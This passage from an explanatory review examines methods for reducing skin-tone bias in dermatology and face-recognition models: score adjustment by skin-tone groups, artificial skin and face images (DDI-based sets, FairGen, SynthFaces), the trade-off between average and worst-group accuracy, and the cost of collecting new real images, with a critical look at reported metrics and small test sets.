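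The researchers then used the groups to adjust the model's scores without retraining it. Within each group, their procedure ranks the faces by score and replaces each score with the one at the same rank in a target distribution shared by all groups. For example, if a score of 0.40 is higher than 70 percent of the scores in a darker-skinned group, and the score at that rank in the shared distribution is 0.55, the procedure changes the 0.40 to 0.55. A setting controls how much difference between groups the procedure allows.

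The last column below measures how strongly the predictions depend on ITA, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for complete dependence.

| Groups used for the adjustment | Accuracy | Dependence on ITA |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick bins | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| K-means, a standard clustering method | 78.3% | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

FairGroups removed over two thirds of the dependence and lowered accuracy by about one point. That drop is hard to interpret, because a model that stops reproducing the annotators' bias will match their labels less often.

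The adjustment evens out how often each group receives the label, but it can't make the model better at telling people within a group apart, because it doesn't change their ranking. It also requires a skin-tone estimate for every new face, whereas weighting and PARADE need these estimates only during training. If someone takes a selfie in dim light, the program may place her in the wrong group and change her score.

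### Artificial images of skin

In July 2026, Carrión and Norouzi released more than 266,000 artificial images made from the 656 photographs in Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). They made them in three ways:

- An image generator painted over the lesions in 334 photographs. After discarding failures, they kept 309 pictures of lesion-free skin.
- A program copied real lesions onto these pictures, giving 80,427 images. This works even for a disease with only one photograph.
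- For diseases with enough examples, about ten or more, they trained image generators to draw the disease. Each generator started from a lesion-free picture and a prompt asking for light, medium or dark skin. This gave 185,400 images.

Lesion-free pictures and those with a copied lesion can keep the skin-type label that dermatologists verified for the original photograph. In the last set, the label is the skin tone named in the prompt, so the starting picture could show a different one. Carrión and Norouzi acknowledge that having dermatologists review the images would improve their quality checks.

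They trained a classifier to separate malignant from benign lesions and tested it on real DDI photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training images | All | Light (I–II) | Medium (III–IV) | Dark (V–VI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real DDI photographs | 82.4 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 89.7 |
| Lesion-free and copied lesions | 81.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 82.9 |
| Prompted images | 84.7 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
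| All artificial images | 86.4 | 88.9 | 84.1 | 86.0 |

Training on artificial images alone raised worst-group accuracy by almost 10 points, but the largest gain was on medium skin. Accuracy on dark skin fell by 3.7 points, which is within the margin of error for roughly 200 images. After further training on real photographs, overall accuracy reached 90.9 percent. Accuracy on light skin was 93.3 percent, so the medium and dark groups together must have averaged about 90 percent.

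These large gains don't show that artificial images can correct a shortage of dark skin images, because DDI already has similar numbers for light, medium and dark skin. The classifier probably benefited from extra variety in general. High accuracy is also easy to reach here, since calling every lesion benign would be right 74 percent of the time. A more informative score measures how evenly the classifier detects cases across skin tones, with 100 meaning perfectly even. It rose from 58.7 with real photographs to 81.9 with artificial ones and 86.6 with both.

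Carrión and Norouzi excluded artificial images based on the test photographs. They do not state whether they also retrained the disease generators without those photographs. If they didn't retrain them, some information about the test lesions could have reached the classifier.

Results were mixed when classifiers were tested on a different collection. A classifier trained on real DDI photographs was right on 60.5 percent of an expert-checked part of Fitzpatrick17k, and one trained on artificial DDI images was right on 74.4 percent. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 43 photographs, in which case the improvement would be six photographs. On dark skin, both classifiers seem to have been right on 8 of 11 photographs, and one trained on real and artificial DDI images together on 6. When Fitzpatrick17k was used for training and DDI for testing, artificial images lowered overall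 accuracy from 79.6 to 74.3 percent.

FairGen, released in June 2026, starts from a collection that is actually unbalanced. Li and colleagues selected 2,150 Fitzpatrick17k images of five diseases, and 10.6 percent of the images showed dark skin. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, by sampling rare combinations of disease and skin tone more often and training it to keep the groups distinct. They also trained it to produce images like those physicians preferred in side-by-side comparisons.

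The physicians judged whether an image showed the right signs of disease but did not assess its skin tone. The generator learned skin tone from the labels in Fitzpatrick17k, and the prompt set the tone of each new image. In a separate blind test, an expert thought the generated image showed the disease better than a real one in 17 of 20 pairs.

Li and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst skin-tone groups, relative to average accuracy. The gap was 0.36 without artificial images, 0.21 with images from FairGen, and 0.41 with images from ordinary Stable Diffusion. Adding artificial images without attention to balance can therefore widen the gap.

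The advertised fairness improvement of 95.9 percent for skin images matches the average percentage change across four fairness scores, one of which tripled. It doesn't mean that FairGen removed nearly all the bias. FairGen's images also don't account for the whole improvement, because Li and colleagues gave more weight to groups with low accuracy when they trained the classifier. For example, three groups with accuracies of 90, 80 and 60 percent would get weights of about 0.83, 0.93 and 1.24.

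### Artificial faces

*SynthFaces* (Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues, 2026), released in October, presents 150,000 generated pictures of about 15,000 artificial people. The collection is balanced by race, age and gender, but not by skin tone, so it could still contain few people with very dark skin.

One program generated an identity embedding to match a chosen race, age and gender, and another turned it into a face. Vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, then voted on whether each face matched its labels. This check and other filters cut the number of identities from 28,000 to 15,000. They also made the ages less balanced, because faults were more common in some groups.

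When Karpukhin and colleagues simply asked the image generator Flux.2 for a balanced set of people, the labels were fairly even, but the faces were much more alike than those produced by their own method. The average distance between a face and its nearest neighbour was 0.20, compared with 0.75 for their method. Adding thousands of nearly identical pictures of a dark-skinned woman would balance the count, but a model would learn little about dark-skinned women from them.

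To test the approach, researchers trained a face-recognition model on 500,000 generated images of 10,000 people and ran it on real photographs. On a test set balanced by race and gender, accuracy differed by 4.3 points between groups, compared with 6.8 and 8.7 points for models trained on two other artificial collections. But the model's overall accuracy on standard test sets was lower. The models also differed in size and number of training images, so balance may not explain the whole difference.

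Karpukhin and colleagues also report the ratio of the worst-off racial group's miss rate to the overall miss rate. Averaged over five standard test sets, this ratio was 1.10 for their model and 1.28 and 1.53 for the others. A less accurate model can get a better ratio without being fairer in absolute terms. If a model misses 5 percent of matches overall and 10 percent in one group, the ratio is 2. If it misses 40 percent overall and 45 percent in that group, the ratio is about 1.1, though the difference is still 5 points.

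### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

A correction can lower average accuracy and still be worthwhile. Suppose a test set has 980 lighter-skinned faces and 20 darker-skinned ones, and a correction lowers accuracy on the lighter-skinned faces from 95 to 92 percent but raises it on the darker-skinned faces from 70 to 85 percent. Average accuracy falls from 94.5 to 91.9 percent. If the two groups were the same size, it would rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent. Whether a correction lowers average accuracy therefore depends partly on the mix of skin tones in the test set.

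The table shows accuracy in percent before and after each correction. These are different tasks, so only the changes are worth comparing.

| Correction and test set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Source of skin-tone labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights by skin type and diagnosis, HAM10000, ResNet50 | 85 → 86 | 25 → 75 (four images) | Pixel colour, for training |
| PARADE, CelebA, margin loss | 83 → 69 | About 61 → 30 | Pixel colour, for training |
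| Score adjustment with FairGroups, CelebA | 79 → 78 | Not reported | Proprietary program, for every new face |
| Carrión and Norouzi, artificial images only, DDI | 82 → 86 | 75 → 84 | Dermatologists and prompts, for training |
| FairGen, Fitzpatrick17k | Roughly unchanged | Not reported; relative spread 0.36 → 0.21 | Crowd labels and prompts, for training |

The study of weighting by rarity reports differences between skin types instead of accuracy for each type. SynthFaces has no skin-tone results.

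The clearest improvement in both columns came from adding images, and the worst losses came from PARADE, which restricts what the network can use. Carrión and Norouzi also had the most reliable labels. If labels were as poor as ITA labels on ordinary celebrity photographs, a weighting scheme would partly be correcting for dim lighting. That might improve a model's results on dim photographs, but a researcher who checked them with the same labels would mistake the improvement for progress on dark skin.

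### Collecting new images

The main reason to collect real images is that the other methods reuse the same few people. A hundred copies of one melanoma, or a hundred artificial pictures based on it, can't show how melanoma looks on other dark-skinned patients. A program also can't copy an acral melanoma from a collection that has none. The evidence for real images is also stronger, since the original DDI study found that training on its diverse photographs closed the performance gap between light and dark skin.

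New collections also allow better labels, because researchers can use a colormeter when they take the picture.

But collecting and labelling images takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues cite FairFace, whose creators had to annotate more than 100,000 images for gender, age and race. Schumann and colleagues recommend five skin-tone ratings per photograph, so adding skin tone to that many images would take more than half a million ratings. By comparison, training one version of FairGen's image generator took 19 to 33 hours.

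Karpukhin and colleagues point out that large face collections may include people who never agreed to take part, some of them children, and that publishers have withdrawn some collections for this reason. Artificial faces reduce the consent problem but don't remove it, because the programs that generate them are trained on real faces.

For diseases that are rare on dark skin, such as melanoma, the main difficulty is waiting for enough patients to come in. Several hospitals could share the work, or researchers could seek out clinics with more dark-skinned patients, but they would still need biopsies to confirm the diagnoses.

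Models trained entirely on artificial images still need to be tested on real ones. Carrión and Norouzi had 11 photographs of dark skin, too few to tell whether a drop from eight correct answers to six was a real decline. They acknowledge that their test sets are too small and ask others to collect more biopsy-confirmed cases with accurate skin-tone labels.
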